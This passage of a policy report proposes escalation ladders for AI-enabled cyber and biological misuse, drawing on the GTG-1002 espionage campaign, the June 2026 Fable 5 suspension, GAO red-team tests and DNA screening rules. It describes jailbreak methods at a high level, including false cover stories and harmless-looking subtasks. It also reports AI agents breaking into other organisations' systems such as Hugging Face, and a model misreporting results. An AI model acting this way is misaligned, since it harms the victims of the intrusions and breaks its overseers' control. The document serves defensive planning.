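| 5 | Joins the national response group, suspends the model if that would help | Reserves computing capacity for victims | Coordinates the national response under ministers or the White House | Switches to manual operation where possible, reports which services still work |

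*Indicators* are traces of an attacker, such as the internet addresses of its servers, that defenders can search for in their own records.

Suppose attackers use a model to break into one water company. This is a level 3 incident. The developer bans them, but they return through stolen accounts and break into two more companies, which raises the incident to level 4. If treatment plants at two of the companies stop working, the incident rises to level 5, even if nobody has proved that the model was involved. The parties can investigate the model's role while they restore the water supply. An attack that begins with two failed treatment plants should go straight to level 5. Levels 4 and 5 would usually count as "significant" incidents under the US severity schema.

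Most of the developer's actions already exist. Tech Policy Press (2024) published a toolkit from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. It includes blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use a model, disabling some of its abilities, allowing only approved users and, as a last resort, shutting it down. A ladder would add an agreed point for using each one. None of them works well on a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies. For those models, the ladder depends almost entirely on cloud providers, agencies and victims.

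Cloud providers need their own duties because they may be hosting both the attacker's servers and the model. Customers can use Anthropic's models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly from Anthropic, so if one of those companies applied a restriction a day late, the attacker would have another day of access.

The agency's column is the weakest in practice because CISA can order civilian federal agencies to patch their software but can only advise most private companies. Enforcing the patching deadline at level 4 would therefore require a contract, a sector regulator or a new law.

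### CISA's AI playbook

CISA already has a voluntary scheme for sharing information at levels 1 to 3. It published the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025 through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) is for companies that develop, provide or adopt AI, but its advice on what to share also applies to other infrastructure operators.

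CISA asks companies to report early signs of trouble before an incident, such as recurring suspicious activity or a newly discovered weakness. Once an incident has begun, it asks how the company detected it, which systems it affects, what methods the attacker used, what indicators the attacker left behind, and what the company has done so far. A company can mark its report to limit how far CISA may share it.

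CISA's analysts then compare the report with what they already know. The comparison is useful because a developer may recognise an attack on a bank without knowing that CISA heard about the same attacker from a hospital the day before. The analysts can warn other victims, work out defences with industry partners and publish advisories.

The playbook lacks most features of an escalation ladder. It has no response levels and does not require companies to share anything or meet deadlines. It also does not specify when a developer should suspend an account or restrict a model. Because it concentrates on the security of AI systems themselves, developers may be unsure whether it covers a criminal who uses a chatbot to attack a hospital.

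CISA doesn't appear to have revised the playbook as of early December 2026. The original predates the first well-documented espionage campaign run mostly by an AI agent and the 2026 incidents in which developers' own agents broke into other organisations' systems.

### The sharing centre that hasn't opened

The Trump administration planned a permanent body for exchanging warnings, the AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. Many industries have an ISAC, which collects threat reports from its members and circulates them. Under the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Department of Homeland Security, the AI testing centre at the Commerce Department (CAISI) and the national cyber director's office were to create the AI-ISAC, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

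In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, could report only an "ongoing policy dialogue" about the planned federal AI-ISAC and knew of no completion date (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). There is no public sign that the centre had opened by early December, so it probably isn't operating. Its name causes some confusion because a private association announced a separate AI-ISAC at the Kennedy Space Center in October 2025 (IACI, *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center*, 2025).

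A new centre for sharing AI threat information may not be necessary. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's centre, argues for using the existing ones in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. It has an obvious interest in that answer, but hospitals and water companies already know whom to call in their own sectors, and during an attack that matters more than having a specialised organisation. In September 2026 the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot that follows this approach. The pilot, with OpenAI and the centre that serves state and local governments, will explore how AI can improve those governments' defences and their response to threats.

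The gap is most serious at level 3. Members of the Frontier Model Forum can warn one another about an attacker, but the Forum doesn't include every developer, and a small power company won't join it.

### Replaying the GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored a group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. A handful of the intrusions succeeded.

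The attackers got Claude to help by claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences. They also divided the operation into small technical jobs that looked harmless on their own. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one sequence, Claude took one to four hours to examine a target, find a weakness and get in, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work.

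Claude also sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

| Level | When the campaign would have reached it | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mid-September 2025, when the sustained activity set off Anthropic's detection | Began an investigation immediately |
| 2 | Probably within hours, because the attackers had to give Claude their targets | Banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" |
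| 3 | When investigators confirmed the first intrusion, probably during the ten-day investigation | Informed authorities and industry partners, improved its filters |
| 4 | Probably never: several intrusions succeeded, but Anthropic doesn't report that the attackers got around the bans | Did not restrict Claude for other users |
| 5 | Never: the attackers stole information and disrupted no essential services | Not applicable |

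Anthropic took most of the actions that the ladder would require up to level 3, though no agreement obliged it to. The main difference would have been the timing of the warnings. Under the ladder, every target would be warned within four hours of the developer identifying it, whereas Anthropic's description of the incident doesn't include how long each target waited. Claude needed two to six hours to get into one victim's database, copy the contents and sort them, so an attacker who kept access for the full ten days could have carried out at least 40 such thefts in a row. The real number was surely much lower, since Anthropic was banning accounts the whole time.

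The ladder would not have helped before the attack was detected. The attackers' cover story worked long enough for them to launch the campaign, and some of Claude's work continued over several days. As with SolarWinds, faster detection might have prevented more harm than a faster response.

Level 4 would have been the wrong choice, though a duty officer could also have made a case for it because government agencies were among the confirmed victims. Restricting Claude Code for every programmer would have caused a lot of disruption to stop a group that account bans were apparently already stopping.

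All of this relies on Anthropic's description of an attack on its own product. The public report names no victims and lists no indicators, so outsiders cannot check it or use it to search their own networks. Anthropic may have given more detail to the authorities and the affected organisations. The level 3 duty to send indicators to other developers matters here because Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, and a banned group can open an account with a competitor the same day.

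### Cutting off an attacker or watching

Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it went. It could have stopped after banning the first account, or left all the accounts open until it understood the whole network.

A developer has good reasons to watch attackers for a while before banning them. Investigators can find other accounts, learn who the targets are and collect evidence for the police. If the developer bans the attackers immediately, they also learn what gave them away, and they may move to a model whose developer watches less carefully, or to one they run themselves.

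But watching is riskier with an AI agent than with a human hacker. If a model can go from first looking at a target to breaking in within an hour, a developer that waits until the next morning to act may be watching a victim lose data. Watching is also much harder for the developer to justify than for a police officer observing a burglar, because the developer is supplying the tool.

A reasonable rule would let the developer watch an attacker only at levels 1 and 2, for up to four hours at a time, and would require the agency's agreement once a real target is involved. While watching, the developer would slow the account down and still warn the target. It would cut the attacker off as soon as there was evidence of a successful intrusion. If the police want longer, they should have to ask in writing and accept responsibility for the delay.

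### Mythos and action on capability alone

On 7 April 2026, before any incident had occurred, Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). The model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old.

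Anthropic gave the model to its launch partners, among them Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in free use so they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare.

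The restricted release doesn't belong on the ladder, because nobody had attacked anything. Crossing a capability threshold should instead affect who may use the model and how quickly the parties respond to later alerts.

The restricted release announced in April gave defenders a useful head start, though possibly a short one. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a general version of a newer Mythos model with filters that blocked dangerous cyber requests and many harmless ones. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It also reported that checking, disclosing and patching flaws had replaced finding them as the bottleneck. A flaw that a partner has found but not fixed still leaves everyone exposed, so a future restricted release should come with patching deadlines and help for the volunteers who maintain much of the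 world's free software.

The restricted release also left one company to decide whose systems should get early protection. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such projects, which would be an improvement. Until then, a government agency could at least review the list of partners and question any important omissions, such as a country's largest water companies.

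### The suspension of June 2026

The US government acted on much weaker evidence on 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, when it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

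Anthropic complied but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

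If that is right, the suspension prevented very little, because attackers could get the same help from another model. It also did a lot of harm, since Anthropic was serving hundreds of millions of people, and defenders lost access to Mythos 5 as well. The government approved access for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

The government's side is harder to assess because it published so little. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). They may have had intelligence they couldn't disclose. They were also dealing with a three-day-old model that its developer considered dangerous without safeguards, and someone had just got past a safeguard. A quick reaction was understandable, but a suspension wasn't necessary.

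Rebecca Hersman compares the episode to a "pickup game" in which government and industry made up the rules as they played. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes a centre where the two sides would routinely pool threat information. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) recommends a standing federal process to collect reports of new bypasses, assess their severity and match the response to it.

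Level 2 of the ladder would have fitted the facts better. Under it, Amazon, Anthropic and CAISI would have examined the same written evidence within hours, while Anthropic limited only the behaviour in question. Anthropic eventually did something similar by training a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

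### Grading a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how much more can the attacker do than with existing tools?
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack does the technique unlock?
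- **Ease of weaponisation:** how much skill and effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily can someone find or learn it?

Anthropic has also promised to monitor the main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock, and to start countermeasures as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is of the most severe kind.

How the partners combine the four scores will matter a lot, because an average can hide large differences in danger. Suppose each score runs from 1 to 5. The Amazon technique might score 1 for capability gain and breadth but 5 for ease and discoverability, because by Anthropic's account it amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Its average is 3. A technique that unlocks devastating attacks but takes a team of experts months to develop might score 5 for capability gain and breadth but 1 for ease and discoverability,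 which also averages 3. The second technique is far more dangerous, because a hostile state would be willing to spend those months.

The parties would do better to let capability gain set the highest level a jailbreak can reach, and to use ease and discoverability to decide how quickly to act. The Amazon technique would then have stayed at level 1 or 2, however simple it was. The expert technique could reach level 4, but the parties might have a few days to prepare.

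### Speed, certainty and the defenders' access

The June suspension was a damaging response to uncertain evidence, but waiting for certainty can be just as bad. At the peak of GTG-1002, Claude made thousands of requests, often several a second. Sam Rubin of the security company Palo Alto Networks told a House hearing in December 2026 that there is "too much data, and it's moving too fast for humans alone" (White, *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*). Palo Alto Networks sells automated defences, but the speed of GTG-1002 supports Rubin's point.

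The parties could act quickly when a mistake would be easy to reverse, and otherwise wait until they are more certain. At level 1, software could limit a suspicious account within seconds, and a person could review the decision afterwards. Legitimate security testers would sometimes lose access, so they would need a way to appeal and get an answer the same day. Restricting a model at level 4 should require both the developer and the agency to agree. If one can't be reached within the two hours, the other should be able to restrict the model alone for a day. The restriction would then end unless both renewed it.

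The other reason for caution at level 4 is that defenders could lose access to the model too. The developer needs a list of verified defenders before an attack begins, so that those defenders can keep using the model when everyone else is cut off. Anthropic now has something close to such a list. In October 2026 it expanded its verification programme for security professionals to three tiers of access, with Glasswing's members in the specialised tier.

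Such a list won't cover everyone who needs it. The only technician at a small clinic, for example, probably hasn't applied. The developer could let the cyber agency vouch for a victim by phone. Attackers will also try to steal accounts that are on the list, so the developer could keep monitoring verified accounts for misuse.

### Is ordinary security enough?

Many security professionals think special arrangements for AI attacks distract from simpler work. Johnson (2026) interviewed several of them for *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, after a series of incidents in which developers' own AI agents got onto the open internet. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne took the incidents seriously but complained that people were using them to support "doomer arguments" when they should have been securing their systems. Matt Hartman, a former senior CISA official,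 pointed to familiar measures such as limiting what agents may do and watching for unusual behaviour.

The record of real attacks mostly supports them. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a February 2026 attack in which someone with little skill used commercial AI services to break into devices with weak passwords and no second login step. Better passwords would have stopped much of it. GTG-1002 relied mainly on freely available hacking tools. According to MeriTalk, Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor, told Congress in December 2025 that AI is "collapsing the time, cost, and skill" that attacks require without creating new threats. Witnesses before the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) likewise stressed basic precautions in state and local government.

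This is a strong argument against spending money on an elaborate ladder while hospitals still lack two-step logins, but a weaker one against having a ladder at all. Most of what operators would do at levels 3 and 4 is ordinary security practice, such as patching and changing passwords. The ladder adds a way to get the developer's evidence to the operator in time. Without that evidence, a bank with good passwords may not know that someone spent last night using a chatbot to study its network. An organisation can also follow every recommended practice and still be running software with a flaw that nobody knew about, like those Mythos found.

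The sceptics are more persuasive about the extreme scenarios. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet" within 6 to 12 months. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, replied that this was "not a credible warning", because Amodei didn't explain how the swarm would break into so many machines, stay there or escape the police. A forecast like that may justify research and planning, but it shouldn't raise the alert level.

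Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, saw no chance of Anthropic's most capable models copying themselves and running in the wild, because they run only on extremely expensive machines in data centres. That is also a reason to expect a shutdown by the developer and its cloud providers to work at level 5. It is less reassuring about smaller models that attackers can run themselves.

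### What Congress heard in December 2026

On 2 December, two House subcommittees took up the argument over whether existing rules are enough at the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's hearing *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (2026). The hearing followed months of incidents involving frontier models, including one in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI software.

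Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit, wanted Congress to require developers to test powerful models for dangerous cyber abilities before release, report serious incidents and give independent evaluators access. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours lighter regulation, preferred that existing law be enforced. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his view that incidents like the one at Hugging Face "trace back to human decisions", since people built the test environments, issued the credentials and supervised the runs. Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, wanted to know where existing laws fall short before Congress writes new ones.

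The main US hacking law leaves a fairly clear gap, because it requires intent to access a computer without permission, and in many of the recent cases no person asked the agent to break in. Chilson proposed holding developers to a standard of reasonable care. An escalation ladder would fit that approach, because a developer that had agreed to warn targets within four hours and then took a month would struggle to show that it had been careful. Plummer's approach would make more of the duties compulsory from the start, which seems better for warning victims, since they have no way to learn what a developer knows.

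One problem would affect the ladder whoever won that argument. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology told the hearing that many organisations lack the resources to respond to attacks and that the government "needs to stand in" for them. A water company with one part-time IT worker can't check its records within hours, patch by a deadline and run its pumps by hand at the same time. The agency would have to take over some of the duties in the last column for such operators, and it would need to identify them before an attack begins.

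## What each party does as biological misuse advances

Almost all of the time available to stop biological misuse comes before anyone is ill, while the evidence is still scattered across several organisations. An escalation ladder for biological misuse therefore consists largely of rules for passing evidence between them.

### Why confirmed harm comes too late

A confirmed break-in can trigger containment in the cyber ladder, but the biological equivalent is a confirmed illness, and by then the disease may have spread. People can often pass on an infection before they feel ill, and doctors and laboratories need time to notice a pattern and identify the cause. In a hypothetical outbreak where cases double every three days, there would be about 25 times as many cases after the two weeks officials took to confirm it.

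There may never be proof that AI played a part. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) points out that if someone deliberately released a virus that already circulates, people would struggle to distinguish the release from a natural outbreak. Toxins don't spread from person to person, so a delayed response endangers fewer people than it would with a virus, but it still comes too late for the victims.

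The best time to intervene is probably when someone tries to move from knowledge to physical material, such as by ordering DNA. Holding a suspicious order for a few days does little harm if the customer turns out to be a vaccine researcher.

### An illustrative four-level ladder

Like the cyber ladder, this one is the author's synthesis, and its time limits are rough guesses. The cyber ladder has an extra level, so "level 4" means something different there. In an incident that involves both ladders, officials should refer to levels by name rather than by number.

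| Level | Trigger | Who sees it first | Whom they tell | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Warning | Repeated requests for dangerous biological help, for which a reviewer finds no innocent explanation | Developer | Other developers, without the user's name, if they may see the same thing | 24 hours |
| 2. Joint assessment | Harmful intent plus the skill to act on it, or skilled work on making a pathogen more dangerous by someone who hides their identity | Developer, or a colleague at a laboratory | A named police or security contact, who brings in a public health biologist | 4 hours, or at once for an explicit threat |
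| 3. Containment | An attempt to get dangerous material or laboratory services that the customer can't justify | DNA synthesis provider, laboratory or border officer | Police, who ask developers and other suppliers what they know | 1 hour, and before anything ships |
| 4. Emergency | Evidence that someone may have released a pathogen or toxin, or is about to | Hospital, public health agency or police | The health agency and police tell each other, then ministers or the White House | At once |

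The duties again add up from one level to the next.

| Level | Developer | DNA synthesis provider | Laboratory | Police | Public health agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reviews the conversations, limits the account, saves the records | Screens orders and customers as usual | Tracks who uses its materials and equipment | Receive no names | Advises on the science if the developer asks |
| 2 | Suspends the account, sends police the user's identity and a summary | Checks for orders from the person if police ask | Confirms whether the person works there and has approval for the project | Assess intent, look for other evidence | Judges whether the plan is realistic |
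| 3 | Looks for linked accounts, alerts other developers | Holds the order, keeps the records | Stops the work, secures the material | Take the lead, find and seize anything already delivered | Puts testing laboratories on call, checks for unusual illness |
| 4 | Gives investigators everything relevant to what the person was making | Does the same with its order records | Helps identify the pathogen or toxin | Search for the person and any remaining material | Takes the lead, tests and treats people, traces contacts |

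Level 2 usually requires both intent and skill because either is common on its own. Many people write angry messages to chatbots, and every working virologist has skills that could be misused.

Suppose a user keeps asking a model for help that it refuses to give, and a reviewer can find no research purpose. This level 1 incident rises to level 2 when the user writes about wanting to hurt former colleagues and earlier conversations show that the user has laboratory training. The developer suspends the account and calls its police contact, who asks DNA companies about the user. One company has just flagged an order from the same person, which raises the incident to level 3. The company holds the order and the police visit the user. Without the ladder, the developer might have closed the account and the DNA company might have cancelled the order without either knowing about the other.

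An incident can also start at level 3, since a DNA company may flag an order from someone who has never used a chatbot. The company should report the order without waiting to learn whether AI was involved.

Suspending accounts won't help if a technique for getting past a model's biological safeguards works for anyone who tries it. In that case the developer should go straight to level 2 and withdraw the affected help from everyone except verified researchers until it fixes the weakness.

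### Panjabi's triggers

Panjabi proposes three triggers for AI and biology, each paired with an action. He excludes cases where an AI merely answers a dangerous biological question, because an answer doesn't show that anyone can use it in a laboratory.

| Trigger | Paired action |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need expert judgement | Independent evaluators test models for dangerous abilities before release |
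| Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern from a synthesis provider, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarking and tracing tools for biological design systems |
| Proof emerges that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Wider screening by DNA synthesis providers, cloud laboratories and makers of benchtop synthesisers |

A sequence of concern is a stretch of genetic code linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Cloud laboratories run experiments for remote customers. Benchtop synthesisers are machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory.

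Panjabi's triggers focus on the point where digital advice becomes physical capability and intervention is still fairly easy. But governments need to take most of the accompanying actions before the trigger occurs. For example, nobody could recognise an AI-generated sequence in an order without tracing tools, so it makes little sense to build them in response to the order. The first and third triggers are also closer to capability thresholds than to incidents. They would justify new rules, but a duty officer couldn't use them to work out whom to call.

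The second trigger is an event and corresponds to level 3. The ladder leaves out the condition that AI generated the sequence, because a dangerous order is equally urgent whether a person or an AI designed the sequence.

### Safeguards that come before the ladder

Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution because the model's test results had improved, not in response to an incident. The safeguards are part of the company's AI Safety Level 3 and include measures that stop the model from helping with certain tasks in developing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

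By September 2026 Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4 was well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. The model's safeguards were mostly meant to keep novices from recreating known weapons, so this conclusion doesn't make them a mistake. Anthropic no longer gives that assurance about its newest models. It released Claude Fable 5 with filters that restrict a much wider range of biology, including work with legitimate uses.

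Filters can also fail without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a setting intended for internal use turned off the blocking and the logging. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its contractors. It later had a model read everything people had typed during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

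This was a near miss and belongs at level 1, with a confidential warning to other developers who might have a similar setting. Anthropic could check what had happened only because it still had the raw transcripts. Developers should make sure that no single setting can turn off both a filter and the record of what the filter would have caught.

### The five cases Anthropic disclosed

In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. It believed it was the first company to publish such evidence about its own platform. The scientists or their suppliers had got around Anthropic's regional restrictions, and some had obscured the purpose of the research.

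| Case | What Anthropic saw | What its filters did | What it says it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A grant application to alter a mosquito-borne virus, for work at a military institute, through a platform that served dozens of life scientists | Blocked the application; Claude later helped edit related research | Banned the accounts, helped take down the networks behind them, told affected AI labs and government authorities |
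| 2 | Weeks of planning by a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models | Banned the account |
| 3 | A complete grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox, which Claude Opus 5 drafted in about an hour | Did not block it | Banned the account |
| 4 | A catalogue of animal venoms and a system for designing new molecules from them, with a medical aim | Largely allowed it | Banned the account |
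| 5 | The redesign of toxins for a national research programme, with progress reports that the researcher wanted kept vague | Largely allowed it | Banned the account |

Anthropic also used what it learned to improve its safeguards. It treats the cases as evidence that state-backed researchers are evading its controls, not that an attack is imminent. It does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. The same experiments can help a government prepare for a natural pandemic or make a virus more dangerous.

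Little is public about notifying authorities. Anthropic mentions government authorities in only the first of the five cases, and doesn't name them, describe what it gave them or report what they did. The only statement that might cover the other four is a general one at the start of the publication, that the company shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". Anthropic may therefore have notified authorities in all five cases or in only one.

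Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Anthropic withheld the names of countries and institutions because identifying the scientists could expose them to harm, and an investigation may still be under way. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether early notice to governments helps. Developers could publish how many cases they referred and how long each referral took without identifying anyone. Anthropic (2026) has proposed that governments require frontier developers to disclose incidents on an ongoing basis.

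Under the illustrative ladder, the first two cases would reach level 2, because skilled people were hiding their identities while working to change dangerous viruses. The other three would probably stay at level 1. Suspending accounts would not have been enough in the first case, where the operator returned within days and later sent biology requests to other companies' models. Developers therefore need to warn one another at level 2 if a banned user is likely to move to another company's models.

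The cases also show a weakness in level 3. The bird flu researcher's group probably already had samples of the virus, so it might never have placed a DNA order for anyone to flag. If a government was funding the work, local police could do little, and the developer's contact would have to pass the case to intelligence officials or diplomats. The ladder is much better suited to stopping an individual or a small group than a state programme.

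### GAO's test of four chatbots

In April 2026, GAO investigators posed as attackers to test four widely used AI platforms, Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, reports that two platforms produced information for a mass-casualty bombing and two for attacks on the electricity grid, each in less than 12 hours. All four platforms' safeguards responded, for instance by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts, but the investigators bypassed them with common techniques. GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

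The information wasn't new. GAO's concern is that the platforms combined it into workable plans within hours instead of weeks or months.

ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO tested each platform only once, on a randomly assigned scenario, and did not disclose which platform produced which result. All four attempts succeeded, which suggests a common weakness, but even if each had only a 50% chance of success, all four would succeed about 6% of the time. The four companies told GAO that they had improved their safeguards since the spring.

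None of the scenarios was biological, so the findings shouldn't count as evidence that a chatbot can guide someone through making a pathogen. Developers also tend to guard biology more heavily than other subjects. The findings do show that a determined user can get past a refusal, so at level 1 a reviewer would decide whether the whole series of attempts justifies moving to level 2.

### Screening DNA orders

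DNA synthesis companies are the most useful checkpoint between a conversation with an AI model and work in a laboratory. Until recently, US screening relied on voluntary guidance and a 2024 framework under which companies attested to their own compliance. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* explains the health department's guidance, which recommends that providers and customers verify every recipient of a sequence of concern and keep records of transfers.

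On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the 2024 framework with a stricter policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main requirements. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesisers, from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen orders above a short minimum length with NIST-verified software, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop synthesisers must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

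A violation of the policy can bring an immediate loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility for more, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. But the policy takes effect in phases and is not fully in force until October 2027. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) advises institutions to start assessing the effects on their research before the purchasing deadlines.

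The policy will create part of the level 3 route. Screening services will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, suppliers will report concerns they can't resolve, and NIST will set standard deadlines. AI developers appear to have no similar duty to report worrying users to the same authorities, so the FBI could receive a report about an order without learning that a developer had banned the customer a week earlier. A shared contact for both industries would fix this fairly cheaply.

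The policy's largest gap is that it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, gives biosecurity experts' reactions. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary screening to verification but doubted that NIST would have enough money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expected the policy to make misuse harder and hoped it would lead companies to screen every customer. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy doesn't require anyone to replace older benchtop machines, and that synthetic DNA is only one route to a dangerous pathogen.

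Congress could pass a law that covers the whole market. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, were pending in November. Panjabi noted in October that the Senate bill had not moved since January. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two into one law that covers every supplier, whoever the customer is, and requires the Commerce Department to issue binding rules within a year. It hopes the law will pass early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

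Support for such a law is unusually broad. In June 2026 the heads of major AI companies joined scientists and AI sceptics in an open letter (reposted by HEAL Security) asking legislators to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. Large US synthesis companies have also endorsed legislation for the whole market, partly because companies that skip screening can undercut them. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) says US requirements could spread abroad because foreign suppliers want American customers, but warns that industry could gain too much influence over the rules.

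Even good screening coverage would leave gaps. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) gives the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation that wants more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. If the 90% applied only to providers that screen, a dangerous order sent to a random provider would have roughly a 72% chance of detection (0.8 × 0.9). That would stop many attempts, but the other levels of the ladder would still be needed.

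### When to tell the police about a researcher

Police are most useful early, when they can talk to someone before anything dangerous exists. But most people a developer might refer early will be innocent, as the earlier example with 10 million users showed. Anthropic's review of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

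A scientist who is mistakenly referred can lose a job or a visa, or be arrested in some countries. Mistaken referrals can also make everyone less safe if they drive vaccine researchers to models with weaker safeguards and no monitoring. The developer often can't tell from the conversation whether a referral is warranted, because a skilled attacker and a vaccine researcher may ask for the same thing.

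The ladder therefore keeps users' names inside the company at level 1. A reviewer can first ask the user to explain the project or prove a link to a research institution. At level 2, the developer gives police the user's identity and a short summary, but police need legal authority to get the full conversations. If police find nothing within, say, 90 days, they delete the file. None of these steps apply to an explicit threat to kill people, because people could die during a delay and the privacy argument is much weaker.

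Most existing procedures start with a government contacting the developer. Anthropic, for example, processes requests for user data from police and governments, including emergency requests. But police can't request records about someone they have never heard of, so the developer has to contact the government first. It should call its own government's contact rather than another country's, because some governments would misuse a scientist's name. That contact can then decide whether to involve another country.

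Verifying researchers in advance would reduce mistakes. Anthropic argues that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. The company would run such a programme and could profit from it, but its cases support the argument, because the filters could not distinguish good intentions from bad in the work on venoms and toxins. If a verified user sets off an alert, the developer could call the institution's biosafety officer before calling the police.

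Verification shouldn't exempt anyone from the ladder. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, although a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove it. A scientist in that position would have passed almost any credential check. If the evidence points to someone senior at the institution, the developer should go directly to the police contact.

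### Warning others without teaching the method

A warning that explains exactly what someone tried to make could help the next person to make it. A vague warning may be useless to a DNA company that has to decide whether to ship an order that afternoon. The parties can handle this by giving each recipient only what it needs:

- **Other developers** need signs that identify the account and the general kind of request, but not the model's answers.
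- **DNA synthesis providers** need the customer's identity and an update to their screening software, which can flag a sequence without explaining to staff why it is dangerous.
- **Hospitals** need symptoms, tests and treatments, but not how anyone made the pathogen.
- **The public** needs to know how to stay safe, and usually needs no warning before level 4.

Secrecy about weak points also has some value. Monrad and colleagues want policies and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which providers might let an order through, so a public ranking of companies that fail screening tests would be a bad idea. GAO similarly redacted its results and shared them with the AI companies on request.

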